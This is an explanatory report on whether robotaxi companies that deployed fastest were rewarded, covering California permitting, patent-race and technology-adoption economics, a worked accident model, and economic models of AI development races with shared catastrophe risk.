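# Did the race to deploy autonomous vehicles reward the fastest movers?

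## What "first" and "reward" mean in the robotaxi race

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire under automated control. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) traces the field back to 2009, when Google began the project that became Waymo. Uber, Apple, Amazon and General Motors later ran their own programmes. Some have closed, including Uber's and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, both after a car under automated control struck a pedestrian. Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

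This report tests the claim that the first company to deploy wins, so a delay for safety does more harm than good. Many people who build AI believe something like this about their own field, and the robotaxi race is one of the few comparable races that have run long enough for some companies to have lost.

The claim that moving fastest pays rests on two beliefs. The first is that a company gains a lasting advantage in profit, market share or survival by entering before its rivals, which is called a first-mover advantage. The second is that this gain is larger than the expected cost of whatever the company skipped to get it. Suppose a safety step takes six months and lowers the chance of a programme-ending crash by *p*. If the company would lose *L* in such a crash and gain *G* by launching six months sooner, skipping the step pays when *G* > *p* × *L*. To use invented numbers, if the programme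 is worth $10 billion and the step cuts the chance of such a crash from 8% to 3%, the step is worth $500 million, and the company should skip it only if a six-month lead is worth more than that. Someone who favours speed can accept this arithmetic and argue that *G* is enormous, while a sceptic can agree that *G* is real but doubt that anyone inside the company knows *p*.

*L* covers only the company's own loss. It excludes the harm to the injured pedestrian and to rivals who face angrier regulators afterwards, so a shortcut could be profitable for the company and still be wrong.

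### Four things people call "fast"

People call a robotaxi company fast because it started research early, carried the public without a driver before anyone else, expanded quickly, or took safety shortcuts. A company takes a safety shortcut when it drops, weakens or postpones a safety step to deploy sooner. In this report, a fast mover is a programme that deploys or expands sooner than its rivals, regardless of whether it started first or took shortcuts.

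Waymo started before Cruise, but Cruise was the first to charge for driverless rides in California. Cruise was half Waymo's age in 2018, according to Robohub's *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?* (2018), and Waymo had already put a very small number of cars on the road with nobody ready to take over. California approved its first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022 and gave it to Cruise. Waymo applied for its own that December and got it on 10 August 2023, fourteen months after Cruise.

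People can therefore cite Waymo on either side, using its early start in 2009 to argue that the first mover wins or its slower pace in 2022 to argue that going slowly is better. A Waymo product manager made the second argument to Meyer, saying that going slowly had proved the right strategy. We can't judge either argument until the people making it say which kind of speed they mean.

Shortcuts need the most care because they do not follow from the other three. A company with a long head start can finish all its safety work and still deploy first, and a late entrant may cut corners without catching up. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Meyer that Google's cash let Waymo move cautiously, while companies that must justify themselves to investors might be tempted to hurry.

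Shortcuts are also the hardest of the four to see, because outsiders can look up launch dates and service areas but lack usable data on how well the cars drive. Brad Templeton, the consultant who wrote the Robohub article, noted that a team can usually get a basic car through an uneventful demonstration within a year, so a visitor learns very little from a smooth test ride. California made companies report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system hands over or a human takes over, but each company counted them in its own way. Templeton put more weight on the decision to take the human out of the car, since lawyers and probably the board would have to accept that risk. That decision is a sensible test of a company's confidence but a weaker test of safety, because an overconfident board would also approve it.

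### Driver assistance, driverless cars and the safety driver

Engineers grade automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly. Tesla's "full self-driving" software was Level 2 in 2024, despite the name. A Level 3 system does all the driving for stretches but sometimes needs a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human, provided the car stays inside its operational design domain: the places, road types, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. Robotaxis are Level 4.

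The gap between Level 2 and Level 4 is wider than it looks from the numbers. Google started with a copilot system that let drivers take their hands off the controls, and concluded that this was unsafe. California law also treats the two levels differently. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) sets out the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, which covers technology that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Driver-assistance cars fall outside that definition, so a carmaker can sell hundreds of thousands of them without any of the permits described below. Those sales are weak evidence of the company's place in the driverless race.

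An autonomous vehicle is first tested with a safety driver, a person in the car whose job is to watch the road and take control when needed. Driverless operation means driving on public roads without a safety driver in the car. A mile with a safety driver does not provide the same evidence as a mile without one, because nobody can be sure what the software would have done alone. Driverless operation can still involve people outside the car. California's driverless pilot programme, for example, requires a communication link between passengers and remote operators.

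### Who gives permission, and who can take it away

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge for it.

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing, and for deployment. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized cars must get them in that order and complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and the operation around it are safe. The DMV must then determine that the cars pose no "unreasonable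 risk". The regulations don't define that phrase, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes, so the department has a good deal of discretion.

The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes the agency's four programmes. The two pilot programmes let companies carry passengers but not charge them, while the two deployment programmes allow fares. Each pair has one programme with a safety driver and one without. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must already hold the DMV's deployment permit and must file a plan for protecting passengers.

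Either agency can suspend a company, but the effects differ. When the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the company's CPUC authority lapses automatically, so passenger service stops too. The CPUC can also suspend a carrier on its own grounds, which would end passenger service but leave the separate DMV permit in place. Commissioner Baker found that existing decisions do not set out a consistent route to reinstatement. In September 2026 he proposed letting CPUC staff restore a carrier once it had regained its DMV permit and shown that the original problem was fixed. The commission was still rewriting its rules at the end of October, while drivers and local officials demanded more say for cities, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

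Cities currently have no veto. When San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars might block its trolleys, CPUC staff replied that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a question for another proceeding (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its permit. On 11 November 2026 the department left Waymo's deployment permit in place but barred its cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after repeated intrusions into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

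The permit system also partly determines how fast companies can expand. In 2024, the CPUC approved a larger service area for Waymo seven weeks after the DMV did. The DMV approved the next big expansion in November 2025, and the CPUC approved it almost nine months later, though Waymo took two of those months to file (dates from Huneycutt). Safety work that a company can finish during such a wait doesn't delay deployment, so the claim that safety work slows deployment is strongest where companies don't have to wait for a regulator.

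There are many such places. Florida lets fully autonomous vehicles operate with or without a human operator present, under Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). Under Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company must submit two documents, a written statement and a plan for how police should deal with the car. In the statement, the company certifies that the vehicle meets certain standards and is titled, registered, licensed and insured, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives.

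Texas required no state authorization until 28 May 2026. It now requires one, but TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes a light procedure in which the company acknowledges a statement on six points, such as the ability to obey traffic law and reach a safe state after a failure. The authorization is free and never expires. Withdrawing it is slower than in California, where the freeway order took effect on the day the DMV changed the permit. The Texas department first gives notice and time to correct the problem, and the company can then ask for a review and a hearing.

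A company can thus become "first" partly by choosing its state. It can also lose permission in one state and formally keep it everywhere else. Waymo, however, stopped freeway rides in all its markets after the November order, which Potter notes covered only California.

### Five measures of reward

"Winning" needs as much care as "fast". Five measures will do the work, and each has a characteristic way of misleading.

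| Measure | What it counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Whether the programme still exists and still runs or develops driverless cars | A rich parent can carry a weak programme for years, or close a promising one |
| Permission to operate | Which permits the company holds, and with what restrictions | The same permission takes far more evidence in California than in Florida |
| Scale of service | Paid driverless rides, cars in service, cities | Cheap fares can buy rides |
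| Profit | Income from rides less the full cost of providing them | Early losses are normal, so they separate good programmes from bad ones poorly |
| Value to investors | What investors receive, or could sell their stake for, against what they put in | Prices follow expectations, which can be wrong for a long time |

Measures of reward can conflict. Robotaxi services were still losing money in 2025 even as they grew, so a ranking by scale may differ from a ranking by profit. A company can also lose permission to operate in one place and still survive. In the spring of 2024, Cruise had lost its driverless service in California but was testing with safety drivers in Arizona. Founders and early backers who sell their shares before the first bad crash may profit from haste even if it proves disastrous for the buyer. A claim that speed was rewarded should therefore specify who benefited and by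 what date.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use mathematical models of races to derive results from explicit assumptions. These models can show, for example, that rushing is worthwhile when the winner takes the whole prize and accidents carry small penalties. Determining whether ride-hailing meets such conditions requires evidence about the actual market.

Experiments are good at isolating causes because they put volunteers into an artificial race and vary one condition at a time. Their weakness is that a volunteer who loses a few dollars in an afternoon is in a very different situation from a board deciding whether to remove the safety driver.

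Statistical studies of other industries often cover hundreds of entrants, many more than the robotaxi race has, and include the failures that popular business histories leave out. But companies choose when to enter. If the better-funded ones enter early, early entry will look profitable even where it has no effect, a problem that careful studies account for.

Investigations of individual crashes provide the best evidence on whether and why a company took a shortcut, because investigators can get documents and testimony that outsiders would not otherwise see. But they investigate only after a crash, so nobody examines a company that took the same shortcut and did not crash. Meyer leaves open whether Waymo avoided the worst accidents through better safeguards or "mere luck", and with so few programmes to compare, a single crash can reorder the whole ranking.

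Fleet data (crashes and miles across all of a company's cars) reduce the role of luck, but only for events that happen fairly often. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a given kind of crash, the data exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*N*. Driving California's minimum of 100,000 test miles without an injury would still be compatible with a rate of about one injury every 33,000 miles. Human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that, so a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles before its record is useful evidence about deaths. Comparisons between fleets also require similar driving conditions, since driving past a freeway construction site is a different test from driving on a dry suburban street.

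## When patent-race models favour haste

The value of launching six months sooner depends on what rivals do in those six months. Economists have studied this since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which firms spend to make a discovery first and the winner takes most or all of the prize. Patents are the clearest case because an inventor who comes second may get nothing, but the same mathematics applies to other contests in which arriving first matters. The classic models help explain how strong the incentive to hurry can be, but they leave out accidents. The worked example below adds a chance that hurrying ends the programme.

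### Buying a chance of finishing first

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, set up the patent-race model that later economists started from. Several identical firms each make a single payment at the outset. The payment buys a hazard rate *h*, the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that it has not yet done so. A firm with *h* = 0.25 per year has about a 2% chance of success in any given month and waits four years on average. Spending more raises *h*, although beyond some point each extra dollar adds less.

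Rivals affect the firm only through the sum of their hazard rates, *a*. The firm's chance of winning is *h*/(*a* + *h*), its share of the industry's total hazard. With three rivals whose hazard rates equal its own, it wins a quarter of the time.

When another firm joins Loury's race, each firm spends less, because its chance of winning has fallen and it has to pay whether it wins or not. The discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are trying. Loury also showed that, for a given number of firms, each one spends more than is best for society. Part of the expected return on a firm's last dollar comes from the chance of taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won, and the firm has no reason to count the rival's loss.

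A year later, Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) kept most of Loury's model but changed how firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost *F* at the start and then *x* per year until somebody wins. If the prize is *V* and the discount rate (the yearly rate at which later money loses value) is *r*, the expected profit is (*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*. An extra rival now makes each firm spend more, because the race will probably end sooner. The firm therefore expects to pay for fewer years, and a slow firm is more likely to win nothing.

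So whether competition makes an individual firm hurry depends on when the firm has to pay its costs. Robotaxi companies pay engineers and safety drivers year by year and can stop paying if they lose, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. Money already sunk into designing a special vehicle is more like Loury's single payment.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. They warned of "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". By risk they meant the chance that a research project fails, so a firm can take too little of it and still be reckless with public safety.

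All these models use a memoryless formula for the discovery date, so what a firm learned in the past has no effect on its chances now (Doraszelski, 2003). A company with ten years of work behind it is no more likely to succeed next month than one that opened yesterday with the same budget. This assumption fits driverless cars poorly, because test miles and engineering experience accumulate. It also means that no firm in these models can have a head start, so we can't use them to work out what one is worth.

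### When a small lead is enough

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate rises with the total time it has spent on research, while its yearly cost stays the same. An inexperienced firm therefore expects to lose money at first and earn it back only later. The prize is large enough to justify the early losses for a firm racing alone, but not for two firms racing each other.

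Suppose one firm can start a month before the other. If both entered, the earlier firm would be the first to reach the point where it expects a profit from staying in, even against an active rival, and nothing could drive it out after that. The later firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the later one never starts.

A one-day lead would drive out a rival as effectively as a one-month lead. The economists called this ε-preemption, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Preemption means moving early to deter or shut out a rival. Surprisingly, discovery is still a matter of luck in this model. The younger firm would have almost as good a chance of winning as the older one, but it gives up because it can never become the favourite.

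The result fails once a follower can overtake, or leapfrog, the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues first showed this by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A firm that is behind may take the lead through a lucky preliminary invention, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower drops out at once, competes up to a certain date, or stays in unless the leader gets through the first stage early. Robotaxi permits also come in stages, and Cruise overtook the older Waymo at the stage of paid driverless rides.

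A follower can also catch up if the leader is slow to notice. In another version of the model, the firms need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm takes zero, one or two steps, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Taking two steps in a period costs more than twice as much as taking one. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step at a time to the finish because that costs less. If two firms are level and close enough to the finish, both take two steps.

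When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. The follower would sprint and catch up if the leader always walked, and would quit if the leader always sprinted, making the sprinting a waste. When the leader has one step to go and the follower has two, the leader walks in equilibrium with probability 2*c*/*V*, where *c* is the cost of a sprint and *V* is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth ten times the cost of a sprint, the leader sprints four times in five, against a follower whose expected gain from trying is zero. A larger prize makes the leader sprint more often.

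In the model, the sooner companies can see a rival's progress, the smaller the lead that makes a follower give up. Robotaxi companies can't easily judge how well a rival's cars drive. If the model is a fair guide, this keeps some companies in the race, and in a hurry, when better information would have led them to quit.

Other models from the 1980s agree about where the pressure is greatest. Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition changes its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about research results and found that the leader worked harder than the follower, and that effort rose as the gap closed. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

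This weakens a leader's argument that it must rush because it is ahead. A company with a comfortable lead has the most room to slow down, and a company far behind may do better to leave than to hurry. The pressure is strongest between near equals. Effort in these models means spending, so they do not prove that closely matched firms skip safety steps. But skipping those steps is another way to raise *h*, and a firm that would spend heavily on speed has the same motive to skip them.

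### Launching before the product is ready

A company can launch a product before it is ready, unlike a discovery, which it can claim only after making it. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied how early two firms will adopt a technology when they choose their own dates.

They built on an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, described in Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). Two firms can adopt a new technology, and adopting gets cheaper over time. A firm that adopts alone takes business from the other, and the first adopter gains more than the second. In Reinganum's model, both firms commit to their adoption dates at the outset. One then adopts early and the other late, and the early one earns more, which is the kind of first-mover advantage people in technology companies usually have in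 mind.

Fudenberg and Tirole removed the commitment and let the firms watch each other. The firm that was going to be second can now do better by moving just before the first, so the first has to move earlier still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best time to launch first is year five, when it would be worth $10 billion, and that launching second is worth $6 billion. Launching first is worth less at each earlier date because the technology costs more. The firms stop trying to launch before each other at the date when going first is also worth $6 billion, by which point the race has eliminated the $4 billion advantage of being first.

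A rush by many companies is therefore weak evidence that launching first brings higher profits. Each company may be right to hurry given what the others are doing, yet the winner may earn no more than the runner-up. Fudenberg and Tirole found two limits to this result. If the gain from launching before a rival is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait and launch late together. With more than two firms, the payoffs need not be equal.

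The incentive to rush can disappear when waiting makes the product better as well as cheaper. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) assumes that quality rises steadily until a firm launches, and compares the value of leading with the value of following at each possible launch date. Following is worth more at first, because the product is still poor, but leading is worth more later. If a leader's ideal launch date falls after that crossover, each firm tries to launch before the other, and both rush. If it falls before the crossover, neither firm rushes. One launches a basic product at its ideal date and enjoys a temporary monopoly, while the other keeps developing, launches a better product and makes more money in the end.

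Dutta and colleagues expected firms to rush when the first entrant can lock in the market, when imitation is slow, or when customers have similar tastes. In their worked example, the patient firm does better when customers differ enough in what they will pay for quality. But in their model, each firm launches only once and cannot improve its product afterwards. A robotaxi company can keep updating the software in cars already on the road, so a later entrant's quality advantage is probably smaller than in the model.

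### Letting somebody else go first

A company may also wait because it can learn from whoever goes first. Hoppe's survey describes a model by Marco Mariotti in which the first adoption shows everybody how good the technology is, so each firm would like another to go first. But waiting delays profits, so each firm weighs that delay against the risk of going first, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts a technology that would have been profitable. In a variant by Sandeep Kapur, each adoption gives only partial information, and the remaining firms play a new waiting game after each one.

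In what economists call a war of attrition, each player wants the other to move first. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) credits Hoppe with showing that an industry can shift from a rush to a war of attrition as the technology becomes less likely to be profitable. By the same reasoning, companies might wait for years while they doubt a technology and then race once someone has shown that it works.

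A firm has a reason to wait even without rivals. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* starts from the idea that an uncertain, irreversible investment resembles a financial option. By committing today, the firm gives up a valuable chance to decide later with better information. Competition gives it a reason to hurry, since a rival may take the opportunity while the firm waits.

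*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) combines the two pressures by giving the second entrant lower costs. In some market conditions both firms in the model compete to enter, while in others each waits to be the follower. The follower enters immediately after the leader only when demand is very high. A company therefore needs to know what kind of market it is in before it can conclude from theory that it should hurry, and *Quick or Persistent* (2015) points out that this is often unclear in advance.

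Robotaxi followers can probably learn only part of what a pioneer learns. They can read the conditions that regulators attach to the pioneer's permit and see how the public reacts to its first crash, but they can't get its driving data. Regulation and public tolerance are the easiest things for a follower to learn about, and also the hardest for a pioneer to test in private.

### A worked example with accidents

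The analysis so far leaves out the possibility that haste causes a crash. The following example, which uses invented numbers, takes Lee and Wilde's expression for the expected prize, *hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*), and adds a hazard rate *q* for an accident that ends the firm's own programme. The accident is private, meaning that within the industry it mainly harms the firm that caused it, and the rival carries on as before. A disaster that also ended the rival's profits, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), needs a different model. Research costs are the same whichever way the firm proceeds, so they drop out of the comparison.

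In any short period, the firm has a chance *h* per unit of time of collecting *V*. Meanwhile the expected value of a prize further in the future shrinks for four reasons. Later money is worth less (*r*), the rival may have won (*a*), the firm may already have won (*h*), or an accident may have ended its programme (*q*). Adding up over all future dates gives

value = *hV* / (*r* + *a* + *h* + *q*).

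Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 per year and the rival's rate is 0.25. A careful firm has *h* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.05, so it would take four years on average to finish and 20 years to have a programme-ending accident. A firm that takes the shortcut has *h* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.20, so it is twice as fast and four times as likely to have such an accident in any given year.

| Prize | Careful | Shortcut | Better choice |
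|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gets a lump sum *V*, runner-up gets nothing | 0.42*V* | 0.50*V* | Shortcut |
| Winner gets *V*, runner-up gets half of *V* | 0.625*V* | 0.625*V* | Tie |
| Winner gets a yearly income that an accident can end | 4.17 years of income | 2.00 years of income | Careful |

**The winner takes a lump sum.** The careful firm's position is worth 0.25*V*/0.60, or 0.42*V*, and the shortcut is worth 0.50*V*/1.00, or 0.50*V*. The shortcut raises the chance that the race ends in an accident for the firm from 9% to 21%, but it lowers the chance that the rival wins from 45% to 26%. With no second prize, an accident and a defeat are equally worthless to the firm, so it accepts a higher risk of an accident in exchange for a lower risk of defeat.

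A faster rival makes this worse. With these numbers, a firm will double its speed if the accident rate that comes with it is below 0.15 plus the rival's rate, *a*. Without a rival the limit is 0.15, and the firm would refuse the shortcut. Against a rival with a rate of 0.25 the limit is 0.40, and against one twice as fast it is 0.65. The limit rises because the programme is worth less when a rival will probably take the prize soon, so the firm has less to lose by gambling with it.

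The rival can reason the same way, so the formula must also include the rival's accidents, after which the surviving firm races alone. Each firm then does better taking the shortcut, whatever the other does. But when both take it, each position is worth about 0.44*V*, the same to two decimal places as when both were careful. Their annual accident rates have quadrupled without either firm gaining anything, which is a more dangerous form of the wasted effort Loury described.

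Now suppose the loser receives 0.5*V* when the rival wins. The careful firm's value becomes (0.25 + 0.125)*V*/0.60 and the shortcut's becomes (0.50 + 0.125)*V*/1.00, which are both 0.625*V*. If the runner-up's share is any larger than half, care is the better choice, because the careful firm is more likely to survive long enough to collect it. Anything a follower learns from the pioneer has the same effect, because it makes second place more valuable.

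**A robotaxi company's prize is a yearly income from fares, which a bad enough crash can end.** A lump sum, by contrast, is safe once the firm has collected it. At a constant accident rate, the fares are worth 1/(*r* + *q*) years of income, which is ten years for the careful firm and four for the one that took the shortcut. Multiplying by the values in the lump-sum case gives 4.17 years for the careful firm and 2.00 for the other. The shortcut is therefore worth less than half as much, although it still gives the firm the better chance of finishing first.

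The accident rate the firm will tolerate also falls, from 0.40 in the lump-sum case to just under 0.09. A faster rival still raises it, but never above 0.15. So at an accident rate of 0.20, the shortcut isn't worth taking, however fast the rival is.

A good reply in favour of speed is that a firm could cut corners to win, then use the winnings to fix the problems. If it could bring its accident rate down to the careful firm's 0.05 on the day it won, the shortcut would be worth 5.0 years of income, and haste would again be the better choice. Haste breaks even if the rate after winning is 0.07. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on whether a company can quickly complete postponed safety work after launch. It may be able to add a missing sensor check quickly, but catching up looks much harder if its managers have got used to overruling their safety staff, or if its fleet is growing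 faster than its engineers can investigate incidents.

### The conditions under which haste pays

The models give the strongest support to haste when five conditions hold.

1. There is one finish line. In a patent race, the loser cannot enter again next year for the same patent. Robotaxi companies compete city by city, so one that loses in Phoenix can still try Miami, with the benefit of what it learned.

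2. The winner takes nearly all. The example tipped towards care once the runner-up's share passed half. Riders can keep two apps on a phone, which leaves room for a second company, though a larger fleet with shorter waits could draw riders back to the leader.

3. The lead lasts. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent income of $1 billion a year is worth $20 billion today. If it lasts only until a rival arrives, four years later on average, it is worth $3.3 billion. Early entry has to create something that rivals can't quickly match, or the race is for a few good years.

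4. Followers have little to learn from the pioneer. Otherwise the pioneer pays for mistakes that others can avoid for nothing. This condition is partly a matter of policy, since a regulator that publishes crash reports makes following cheaper.

5. Accidents do not cancel the prize. In California they can, since a suspended permit also stops the fares. For the company, that is close to the case of an income that an accident can end, while an early investor who sells out soon after the launch collects something more like a lump sum.

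## Models of AI races in which a disaster harms every competitor

The worked example above assumed that an accident hurts only the company that causes it. Economists who model AI races usually assume a shared disaster, which reduces or destroys every competitor's payoff, whoever caused it. The extreme case is human extinction. Among competitors, a robotaxi crash mainly hurts the company responsible, though it can hurt rivals too.

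We might expect firms to take more care when one accident can ruin them all. The same example shows why they may not. Let *q′* be the rival's accident rate. A rival's accident now ends the firm's own hopes as well, so the lump-sum prize is worth

value = *hV* / (*r* + *a* + *h* + *q* + *q′*).

With the same speeds and accident rates as before, the firm's position is worth:

| | Rival is careful | Rival takes the shortcut |
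|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 0.38*V* | 0.24*V* |
| Firm takes the shortcut | 0.48*V* | 0.34*V* |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by taking the shortcut, whatever its rival does, but if both take it, each gets 0.34*V*, compared with 0.38*V* if both are careful. When an accident harmed only the firm that had it, the firms did about as well when both took the shortcut as when both were careful, because each had a chance of staying in the race alone after the other's accident.

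The firm will also tolerate a higher accident rate in exchange for double the speed. The limit rises from 0.15 + *a* to 0.15 + *a* + *q′* because a reckless rival may destroy the prize before anyone collects it, so the firm has less to protect. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argued that such a race stops only if firms bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculated how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

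### Trading safety for speed

The example treats defeat and disaster as equally bad, but the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets how bad they are relative to each other vary. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

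In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

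If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At any higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win. As in the patent-race models, the pressure to cut safety is greatest when the top two teams are close in capability.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

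| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | Five teams | *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, but in one case it lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1%. In that case, each team knows only its own capability and the weak teams take the risks, but a weak team is less likely to win when five teams compete.

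The risk of disaster depends heavily on *e*. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the first-mover advantage may not be especially strong or because the disaster may threaten the wider economy. The argument that competition erodes safety also assumes a first-mover advantage, which may be weak, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield caution in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

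### More companies in the race

More recent papers disagree about whether extra competitors add danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

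They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The *q′* in the limit above reflects this reasoning. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether that makes its arrival safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

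A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the effect of a newcomer depends on what it adds. If every new lab brings a fixed amount of extra hazard, each lab may slow down as the field grows, although the total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, which went up to five labs. The number of companies in a race is therefore a poor guide to its danger unless we also know whether newcomers split existing resources or bring their own.

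### How far firms go before they stop

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment whether to keep advancing their technology. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently destroy both firms' profits, and the risk of disaster at any moment never falls as the technology advances. A firm that stops cannot restart. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

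A firm that is level with its rival weighs the percentage by which going on would raise its profits each year against the hazard, which threatens all of those profits. The race has a ceiling at the point where the hazard catches up with this gain, calculated as if the rival were about to stop. The firms never pass the ceiling if each sees at once when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. A firm left alone there would want to stop immediately, so whoever stops first can count on the other to follow. There is also a floor, since the more advanced firm always gets at least as far as it would have gone if its rival had never started.

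The ceiling is the point at which further progress stops being profitable, and it can come long after progress stops being safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm that is level with its rival increases its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year by continuing, if we read their unit of time as a year. The hazard of a disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. The floor is then at 1.9 years, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 44%, and the ceiling is at 3.5 years, when that chance is 78%. In the equilibrium they plot for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling.

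The ceiling may fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, this happens only if the average delay in detection exceeds 15 years. With a hazard of 0.55, their formula gives a threshold of six years. A company probably could not halt its main research for that long without its competitors hearing of it, so slow detection alone looks like a modest problem in this model.

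The outcome is worse if each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. With a hazard of 1 a year and an average detection delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational, if each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms may still race for ever, but the maximum probability of this falls quickly as trust grows. At the lower hazard of 0.55 a year, disaster is certain unless each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 44% or more. This threshold is higher because racing is less deadly, so a firm gives up more if it stops and its rival does not.

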